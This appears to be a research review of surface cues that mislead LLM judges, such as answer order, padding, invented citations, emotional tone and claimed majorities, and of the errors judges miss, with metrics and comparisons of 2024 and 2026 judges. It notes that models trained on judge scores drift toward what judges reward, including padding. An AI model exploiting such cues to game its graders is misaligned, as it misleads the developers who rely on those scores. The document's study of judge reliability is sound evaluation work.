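# Surface cues that still mislead language-model judges as models grow and learn to reason

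## Model judges, surface cues and how a blind spot is measured

A model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use model judges because most of what people ask chatbots for, such as a travel blog post, has no answer key. Older automatic metrics compare an answer's wording with a reference answer, so they fail on questions that have many good answers. Human graders can handle these questions, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using model judges instead in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another.

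That figure still allows for systematic mistakes. Some come from surface cues, which are features of an answer or its presentation that can change a verdict without bearing on quality, such as length, layout, a confident tone or a citation. Others happen when the judge misses an error in the answer. A blind spot is a cue that regularly misleads a judge or a kind of error that it regularly misses. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but not every blind spot has necessarily shrunk.

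### What a judge does and who relies on it

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Ranking ten models this way takes 45 match-ups, and ranking a hundred takes 4,950. In single grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it. This takes less work, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Where a trusted solution exists, a developer can also give it to the judge as a reference answer. Many newer benchmarks instead supply a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one at a time. In HealthBench, a set of medical questions for chatbots, clinicians wrote the criteria for each question.

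*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research assistants, matches each judging format to its uses. Single scores suit filtering, where a developer keeps only the answers that score well, and reward modelling, where a model in training learns to raise its score. Pairwise verdicts are used in preference training, which pushes a model towards answers like those that win many comparisons. Picking the best of several candidates suits systems that draft an answer many times and show the user one.

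A fault in the judge distorts the ranking on a leaderboard. It does more damage in training, because the model drifts towards whatever the judge rewards, including padding. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail* that an error no criterion covers is not penalized in training, and they cite evidence that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

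### Reacting to the wrong thing, and failing to react

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, treat a verdict as a function of the answers' quality, their task-irrelevant attributes such as tone or length, and the surrounding context, such as a note that most people prefer answer B. They call it a judgment bias if the verdict shifts systematically while quality stays fixed, and a judgment error if the judge misjudges the quality itself through lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning. In one of their examples of an error, the question asks for the square root of 36. One answer gives 6, and the other gives 7 and adds that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that picks the second answer does so because it failed to check the arithmetic, not because of the answer's style.

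*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice broken reasoning behind a correct result, among twelve biases. Zhou and colleagues object that this mixes up what a judge cannot do with what it favours. The distinction matters for forecasts because models should gain missing knowledge as they become more capable, but they have no similar reason to lose a preference for long or polished answers. A better learner might even pick up that preference more faithfully from its training data.

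The two failures also need opposite tests. Researchers test for a reaction to a cue by making an edit that doesn't affect quality and checking whether the verdict stays the same. To test for a missed error, they make an edit that lowers quality and check whether the verdict changes. A judge that never changed its verdict would pass the first test and fail the second.

### The findings of 2023 and 2024

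Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for both failures. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two answers of similar quality, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test is harsh, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so a five-item list grew to ten items with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases. GPT-4 did so in only 2, though it had changed about a third of its verdicts when the order of the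 answers was switched.

The missed errors came from mathematics. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts, a false acceptance rate of 70%. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the count to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3, though ten questions is a tiny sample. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer misled it when it was judging, so a missed error doesn't necessarily mean the judge lacks the knowledge to catch it.

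A year later Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, ran the error test on a larger scale, under the name FBI. They started from 500 prompts with long answers by GPT-4-Turbo and had the same model add flaws such as spelling mistakes, swapped names, wrong units or a missing fact. Students checked every altered answer by hand. The final set had 1,884 flawed answers in 22 categories, plus 516 harmless rewrites that should not lower the score. On average, five judges missed the drop in quality in more than half the cases.

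When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time, with an explanation, it gave the flawed version the same score as the original for 54% of factual answers and 25% of reasoning problems. When it had the original as a reference, it gave the flawed version full marks for 11% of factual answers and 4% of reasoning problems. A detailed rubric raised the 54% for factual answers to 73%.

The harmless rewrites, included as a control, showed that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was strict with all answers rather than good at spotting flawed ones. When it had a reference answer, it gave full marks to flawed answers in at most 5% of cases, which made it look like the best judge, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

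Later judges also miss errors. *Time to REFLECT* planted one flaw at a time in the working logs and final reports of research assistants and had 14 judges score the clean and flawed versions separately. Counting ties as misses, the best judge in each category scored the clean version higher for 46% of reasoning flaws, 55% of tool-use flaws and 48% of flaws in reports.

Farrow and colleagues planted medical errors, such as wrong doses and missed contraindications, and found that rubric scores often did not change. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management. In a separate test with ready-made pairs of correct and false medical answers, deleting the rubric criteria that check specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. Much of the blind spot therefore comes from what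 the rubric asks for, and a more capable judge using the same rubric would have it too.

### What "stronger" can mean

People call one judge stronger than another for three largely unrelated reasons. It may differ in scale, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) than a smaller model from the same family. It may belong to a newer generation, for which the developer changed the training data, the methods and often the size at once. Or the developer may have trained it to think at length before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). This reasoning training differs from asking an ordinary model to explain itself, which is all that Zheng and colleagues did when they cut GPT-4's failures from 14 to 6.

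The scores in *Time to REFLECT* show what goes wrong when these are not separated. The paper tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three sizes, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. On flawed reports they caught 14.5%, 39.5% and 27.0%, so the middle size did best. On reasoning flaws, the two smaller models caught almost none (0.7% and 0.0%), while the largest caught 25.0%. Size itself is hard to compare here, since the largest model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at each step. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 4.5% of the reasoning flaws and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 32.6%. The later model is a generation newer, and Google also trained it to think before answering, so either change could explain the improvement.

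For most commercial judges, nobody outside the company can separate the effects of size, training data and reasoning training. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 but could not attribute the differences to size or training data, because the companies do not publish the data and disclose only some of the sizes. To isolate one factor, researchers need models of several sizes from one family, or two models that differ only in reasoning training.

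### Four measures

Suppose a judge compares $N$ pairs of answers. For pair $i$, let $g_i$ be the answer that is in fact better, $y_i$ the judge's first verdict, $y'_i$ its verdict when it receives the identical prompt again, and $\hat y_i$ its verdict once a cue has entered the prompt. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues defined the first two measures for CALM, their collection of bias tests:

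$$\text{robustness rate (RR)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

$$\text{consistency rate (CR)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y'_i = y_i]$$

The second is there because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge may change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Robustness alone mixes that noise with the effect of the cue. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract:

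$$\text{excess} = (1-\text{RR}) - (1-\text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

One of their own results shows why it is needed. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9 verdicts in 100 when they sent the original prompt again, and about 8 in 100 when they added a note that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. Without the first figure, the second would look like a small bias.

Zhou and colleagues measure something narrower. They look only at verdicts that were right to begin with, so that pairs the judge could not handle anyway do not count against it:

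$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = g_i \text{ and } \hat y_i \neq g_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = g_i]}$$

An invented example shows how the four relate. A judge compares 100 pairs and gets 80 right. When a cue is added, 10 of the correct verdicts become wrong and 2 of the wrong ones become right. When the judge is given the original prompts again, 4 verdicts change.

| Measure (invented example) | Calculation | Value |
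|---|---|---|
| Robustness rate | (100 − 12) / 100 | 0.88 |
| Consistency rate | (100 − 4) / 100 | 0.96 |
| Excess | 0.96 − 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Bias sensitivity rate | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Accuracy before the cue | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Accuracy with the cue | (80 − 10 + 2) / 100 | 72% |

The numbers measure different things, so a study that reports only one can miss what another would show. Accuracy can hide changes in the judge's verdicts because those that turn right offset those that turn wrong. If 10 wrong verdicts had turned right instead of 2, accuracy would have stayed at 80% even though the judge changed 20 verdicts. The sensitivity rate does not subtract noise. If 3 of the 4 verdicts that changed on the repeat were originally correct, then 3 of the 80 correct verdicts, or 3.75%, would have turned wrong without any cue.

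The excess has a flaw of its own, though a mild one. If chance and the cue both act on the same pair, the verdict flips twice and ends up where it began. Let the cue alone change a share $q$ of verdicts and let chance change a share $r = 1 - \text{CR}$, independently. A verdict then differs from the first one only if exactly one of the two acts:

$$1-\text{RR} = q(1-r) + (1-q)r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{excess} = q(1-2r) = q(2\,\text{CR}-1)$$

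In the example, $q$ is 0.08 / 0.92, or about 0.087, so the excess understates the cue's effect only slightly. For a judge with a consistency rate of 0.91, it understates the effect by about 18%. The excess does not overstate the effect, provided that random verdict changes are as common on the altered prompts as on a repeat. Sample size is a bigger concern. Lukassen and colleagues say there is a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 0.05, and an excess of 0.08 with 100 pairs would not meet that criterion.

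The calculation above assumes that the edit should not change the verdict. If the edit instead adds a flaw to the better answer, the verdict should switch, so an unchanged verdict is a failure and the excess becomes RR + CR − 1. The rates of 0.88 and 0.96, which are respectable in a test of cues, would then give an excess of 0.84, meaning that the judge overlooks most of the flaws.

### Where the cue sits

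A judge's bias toward a surface cue causes errors only when the cue is on the worse answer, and a bias against it causes errors only when the cue is on the better one. A test that puts the cue only on worse answers, or only on better ones, will therefore miss one of these biases and may make it look like accuracy.

Before any citations are added, a judge that distrusts them gets 80 of the same 100 invented pairs right. When researchers attach a citation to the worse answer in every pair, none of the 80 correct verdicts change and 12 of the 20 wrong ones become right, because the judge now avoids an answer it used to pick. Accuracy rises to 92% and the bias sensitivity rate is zero, but the robustness rate is 0.88, the same as in the earlier example, where accuracy fell. When the citation is attached to the better answer instead, 40 of the 80 correct verdicts become wrong and accuracy drops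 to 40%. If the pairs were easier and the judge had every verdict right from the start, a citation on the worse answer would change nothing, and the judge would look perfectly robust.

Many tests put the cue on the worse answer because their designers suspected that judges reward padding and citations. Zhou and colleagues' test set, JudgeBiasBench, strips stylistic cues from the better answer and adds them to the worse one, so its sensitivity rate cannot detect a judge that punishes those cues. Ye and colleagues saw an early sign of this problem when they rewrote answers in an emotional tone. Accuracy tended to fall when they rewrote the better answer and rise when they rewrote the worse one. Answer order can cause a similar problem. According to Lukassen and colleagues, CALM's data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that habitually chooses the first answer would look accurate.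 They shuffled the order and tested padding and citations on both the better and the worse answers.

Placing the cue on both sides shows whether a judge favors or penalizes it, but not whether the judge is wrong to do so. The citations in these tests are fake, and some are implausible, so a judge may be right to mark down an answer that includes one. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question would take a test with real citations.

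## Audits of judges on existing answer pairs

The easiest way to look for a judge's blind spots is to collect its verdicts on existing answer pairs and check how they relate to trusted labels and to features such as length. Nobody has to write or edit an answer, so one audit can cover many judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The oldest judges dated from spring 2024, and the newest included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

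The team used three benchmarks. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose an answer or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and it separated the judges more sharply than MT-Bench but less sharply than JudgeBench. The team switched off built-in reasoning or cut it to a minimum for most judges that had it, so the results don't show how these judges perform when they reason at length.

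### Agreement corrected for chance

A judge that guesses will still match some of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which judge and label agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common labels and no ties, $p_e$ is one half and kappa is $2p_o - 1$. GPT-4o matched 66.7% of the JudgeBench labels, which gives a kappa of 0.33, close to the 0.309 that Norman and colleagues report.

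Agreement and kappa are much further apart on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o has 83.2% agreement but a kappa of 0.451. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels. But with chance agreement of one third, 83.2% would give a kappa of 0.75. Ties are a likelier cause, because the 83.2% leaves out pairs on which the experts declared a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. With the same chance agreement, a kappa of 0.451 corresponds to about 63% agreement. A judge would get roughly that if a quarter of the labels were ties and it missed them all, while still agreeing with the experts on 83.2% of the other pairs. So kappa on MT-Bench probably depends in part on how readily a judge declares a tie.

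### Correctness and preference

| Judge | Release | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Position bias | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.309 | 0.451 | 0.045 | 0.0031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.283 | 0.465 | 0.057 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.053 | 0.0026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 0.578 | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.289 | 0.406 | 0.192 | 0.0011 |
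| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.875 | 0.489 | 0.004 | 0.0032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.841 | 0.511 | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.606 | 0.457 | 0.083 | 0.0018 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.013 | 0.0046 |

Kappa on JudgeBench rises from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, while kappa on MT-Bench barely changes across the same models. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

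The difference comes from the labels. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from hard questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both answers, style reveals little about which is right. A judge has to find the error, so the rise in kappa is fairly direct evidence that newer judges miss fewer errors.

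Some of the rise may be an artefact. Tan and colleagues warn that the set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o because its wrong answers are mistakes GPT-4o made, which would exaggerate the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The source questions are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Neither point explains why GPT-5.4-mini, released in the same month as GPT-5.4, scores below GPT-4.1, so a newer judge is not necessarily better at finding errors.

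MT-Bench leaves less room for improvement. GPT-4o already matched the experts on 83% of the pairs where they picked a winner, about as often as humans agree with one another. Because scores measure agreement with the experts, a judge loses a point when it spots an error the expert overlooked and gains one when it shares the expert's taste for a long or tidy answer. The flat scores are therefore poor evidence that judges have stopped improving, and they can't show whether judges have become harder to sway.

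### Answer order

An audit can isolate position bias by swapping the order of two answers, which leaves their content unchanged. Norman and colleagues showed judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. This gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Most frontier models show little bias, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) are more biased than GPT-4o. Across three OpenAI releases, position bias rose while kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled.

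This average can hide changes that cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 has a position bias of only 0.020, yet it changed 18.1% of its verdicts when the answer order changed, almost as many as Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). Qwen's changes mostly went one way, and they come from position, since its verdicts were nearly identical when it judged the same prompt again. MiniMax's verdicts varied more on repeats, and its changes went both ways.

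The Qwen figure seems inconsistent with the stated formula, because a judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts can move the first answer's win rate by at most half of that, about 0.095. Norman and colleagues may have reported the gap between the first and second answers' win rates, which is twice as large. Their values are safer to use for ranking judges than as percentages.

### A length effect of almost zero

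To measure sensitivity to length, Norman and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between each judge's verdicts and the length of answer A minus that of answer B. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. They measured it only on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges had values between 0.0004 and 0.0103. They conclude that this sensitivity has fallen substantially over the past two model generations.

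The audit itself does not show this decline. The correlation is 0.0031 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6. The decline appears only in a comparison with studies from 2023, and Norman and colleagues describe those studies' results as shares of variance, which are a different quantity from correlations.

Human labels make the near-zero correlations harder to believe. On the documentation page of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots with a model judge, crowd workers preferred the clearly longer answer 64% of the time, and judges based on GPT-4 did so 60% to 74% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the human majority in 62.2% of cases. Suppose the MT-Bench experts also favoured the longer answer 64% of the time, and a judge agreed with them on 83% of pairs. A correlation of zero means, roughly, that the judge picks the longer answer half the time. For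 that to happen, the expert must have chosen the longer answer and the judge the shorter one in about nine in ten of their disagreements. All 21 judges, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen to Claude Opus 4.6, would have to disagree with the experts in this way.

The MT-Bench experts may have cared less about length than crowd workers do. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that every group of judges favored longer texts, experts the least and GPT-4 the most. If the MT-Bench experts chose the longer answer only 55% of the time, about two thirds of a judge's disagreements with them would have to favor the longer answer, which is much more plausible. Computing the same correlation for the human labels would settle how much the experts favored longer answers.

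The values are also suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so a judge unaffected by length would often score beyond ±0.01 by chance. The 21 values are not independent, because the judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, but they are still tightly clustered. An error in the calculation could explain this. If it pooled both answer orders but kept the length difference from the original order, a preference for long answers would count as positive in one half of the data and negative in the other, and would cancel out. The published definition does not make clear whether this happened.

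Other work on existing pairs does find an effect of length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a regression on answers to research questions in which Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer responses. In controlled experiments that deliberately vary length, *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that some model families prefer longer answers and Claude prefers shorter ones.

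Norman and colleagues used a single pairwise prompt and one definition of length bias, and they warn against generalizing from their result or concluding that the problem is solved. They still recommend that people who validate judges stop treating length bias as a prominent concern under standard pairwise prompts. One unexplained set of near-zero correlations on one benchmark is too little evidence for that advice.

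### The length correction of 2024

Length bias had already led the developers of AlpacaEval, a major leaderboard, to change how they ran it. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit the bias. The baseline model's win rate is 50% by definition. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

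Their correction fits a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability, to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The model term represents the model's quality, and the instruction term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. $\Delta$ is the difference in length, and the tanh function flattens out so that very large differences count little more than large ones. After fitting the weights, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate as if both answers were equally long. The concise and detailed versions then score 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though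 the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction treats length as a nuisance, so any real value in a longer answer goes out with it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, dispute the premise that judges like length too much. They compared six judges with human ratings of the same answers, using a model in which the judge's score $Z^l$ is a rescaled human score $Z^h$ plus systematic deviations:

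$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

$X$ holds measurable features such as length and the amount of bold text, and $\gamma$ gives the extra weight the judge puts on each one compared with people. The extra weight on length was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so they rewarded long answers less than people did. On Chatbot Arena data they also rewarded bold text more than people did. The length gap was smaller for GPT-4.1 (−0.54) than for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano (−2.05), but each judge's coefficients are on its own scale, so their sizes are hard to compare.

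Both findings can be true, since a judge may favour long answers and still favour them less than the public does. Whether that counts as a bias depends on whether the developer wants a judge that predicts people's votes or one that ignores length unless the extra text adds something.

### Why correlations cannot settle it

Long answers are often better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem adds both length and quality. They found that length was the strongest style factor in public votes, well ahead of headers, bold text and lists, but they call their analysis observational because length and quality can increase together.

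Let $q$ be the difference in quality between two answers and $\ell$ the difference in length, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them. Suppose a judge's leaning is $s = aq + b\ell$ plus random noise. Then

$$\text{Cov}(s, \ell) = a\rho + b$$

An audit that compares verdicts with length measures the whole sum, not just the bias $b$. With $a = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, a judge with no length bias shows a covariance of 0.3, while a judge that penalizes length, with $b = -0.3$, shows a covariance of zero. A near-zero correlation on MT-Bench could therefore come from judges that mark down long answers, if the longer answers there tend to be better.

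Adding quality to the regression would separate the two terms, but nobody can observe quality directly. Human ratings are the usual substitute, but they reflect the raters' own taste for length, so Maia Polo and colleagues can estimate only how judges differ from people. They also describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects. Layout makes the effects harder to separate. They began with 47 features, many of which rose and fell together, and had to merge them into clusters before estimating anything.

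In some datasets, the effect of length cannot be separated from that of quality. In the original pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, so a judge that only counted words would have scored almost perfectly. Annotators later compared some pairs again with the lengths reversed. *RATE* (2024) describes a method for testing reward models, which give answers numerical scores for use in training. The method rewrites an answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, so that both versions carry traces of rewriting. Its estimates differed substantially from those of simple comparisons, which suggests that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

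## Controlled edits to answers, tried on judges of 2024 and 2026

An experiment can separate the effect of length from that of quality, which a correlation cannot do. The researcher takes a pair of answers, tries to change only one feature of one answer, and asks the judge again. If the verdict changes more often than when the judge sees the unedited pair again, the edit caused the difference. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only the intended feature, and in several of the tests below it probably changed more.

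### How CALM makes its edits

Ye and colleagues built most of CALM on two sets of answer pairs. For the first, they had GPT-4-Turbo write two correct answers to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, with instructions to make one less clear and less coherent. For a question about the price of a pen that costs a dollar less than a magazine, the better answer works through the sums in plain sentences, while the worse one reaches the same result in slang and calls the reader "dude". The second set has 439 questions from public datasets for preference training, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

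GPT-4-Turbo also made the edits that depend on an answer's wording. It padded answers with redundant phrases, rewrote them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and added citations to an invented book, web address or quotation from a famous person. The other edits used fixed templates, such as swapping the two answers, naming a well-known model as the author of one, or adding a claim that 90% of people prefer one.

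None of the six judges that Ye and colleagues tested in 2024 was the most consistent under every cue. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept only 57% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, the lowest of the six, but it kept 80% when an answer was given an emotional tone, the highest. GPT-4o kept 98% when the worse answer was longer and 70% under an emotional tone. Cues changed more verdicts in the preference set, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the smaller gap in quality between its answers. Some of those changes were noise, because the judges changed 7.5% to 14.4% of their verdicts on this set when given the same prompt again.

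### The same tests two years later

In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's twelve tests and added three of their own. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, but they sent the same prompts to seven ordinary judges for comparison. CALM had already tested two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other five date from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge received 13,251 edited prompts once and 972 original prompts twice. The researchers instructed the judges to give a short explanation before the verdict and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

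The table gives the excess for each test, in verdicts per 100. Bold marks the cases that Lukassen and colleagues count as a bias, where the whole confidence interval lies above 5. In the last test, GPT-4-Turbo introduced flaws into the reasoning of the better answer, so the figure is the number of flaws the judge missed.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
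|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | **37** | **21** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | **16** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | **19** | **14** | **13** | **10** | **17** |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | **13** | **12** | **32** | **14** | 9 | 12 | **12** |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | **14** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **29** | **26** |
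| Emotional tone on either answer | **17** | **30** | **38** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **35** |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | **15** | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | **10** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Note about an assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | **7** | 1 | 4 |
| Note about an assistant's identity | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
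| Broken reasoning in the better answer | **35** | 1 | 7 | 5 | **10** | 4 | 2 |
| Mean of the twelve tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |

The mean depends heavily on which tests it includes, so the individual rows are a much better guide to whether judges are getting harder to mislead. Over all the tests, the newer judges show no improvement on GPT-4o, with means of 8.6 to 11.3 against its 8.7. Over the nine tests from CALM, four of the five newer judges do better than GPT-4o, with means of 7.1 to 7.9 against its 9.2. They lose that lead on the added tests, two of which put a cue on the better answer.

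Claims about the answers now sway judges much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a claimed majority in 15 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and more readily when the majority was larger. The 2026 judges did so in 6 or fewer, but GPT-4o was already at 3, so the improvement on this cue came before 2026. Notes that identify one assistant as, for example, a woman or a refugee change no more verdicts than the neutral note does. Lukassen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of fairness, since identity rarely appears in real text as a single added sentence.

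GPT-4o was tested in both CALM and the rerun, so the rerun also gives a rough check on CALM. GPT-4o kept about as many verdicts in both when the answers swapped places (74% in the rerun, 78% in CALM) and under an emotional tone (69% and 70%). With the added notes, it kept more in the rerun than in CALM: 90% against 79% for the food note, and 93% against 81% for the identity notes. Ye and colleagues ran their judges with more randomness, but GPT-4o repeated 92.5% of its verdicts in CALM and 95.4% in the rerun, so randomness explains only a small part of the gap on the notes. The findings on order and tone look solid, but CALM's findings on the added notes look shaky.

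### Answer order

Position bias fell the most. When the answers swapped places, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance and GPT-4o changed 21 more, mostly because they favoured whichever answer came first. The estimate for every 2026 judge is 6 or lower, but the confidence intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9, so a small bias remains possible. These two judges changed about 15% of their verdicts after the swap, but they also changed about 9% when given the same prompt again, so a developer who asks them only once will sometimes get a verdict that a second try would change.

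Two other studies of answer order seem to disagree with the rerun, one finding less bias and the other more. *Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, tested five judges between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Each judge saw 50 pairs of identical answers. The preference for the first position was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, even for GPT-4o, which had an excess of 21 in the rerun. This is probably because Soumik's judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical texts, while Lukassen and colleagues made theirs pick a winner between different answers. Soumik's test therefore would not detect a judge that uses order to settle close calls.

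Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found more sensitivity to order than the rerun did. The November 2026 study compared decision models with four ordinary judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. These four judges gave a verdict and a probability but no explanation. On the hard pairs of JudgeBench, Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7%, and the two judges that reasoned changed 1.4% to 2.6%. Some of Haiku's 29.3% must be noise, which Subramanian did not measure by sending these judges the same prompt twice, but the figure is about double the 15% that the same model changed in the rerun. JudgeBench is harder than CALM, and a judge that explains itself may weigh the answers more evenly, but we can't tell from these two studies which matters more. Position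 bias has nearly gone from judges that explain their verdicts on ordinary pairs, but a small judge that gives a verdict on hard pairs without explaining it may still have a good deal of it.

### Padding, from reward to penalty

An excess shows how many verdicts changed but not in which direction. For padding, citations and tone, the direction matters more than the size. The next table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts that went to the answer with the cue. A positive figure means the cue made the judge more likely to choose that answer.

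| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Citation on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Citation on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

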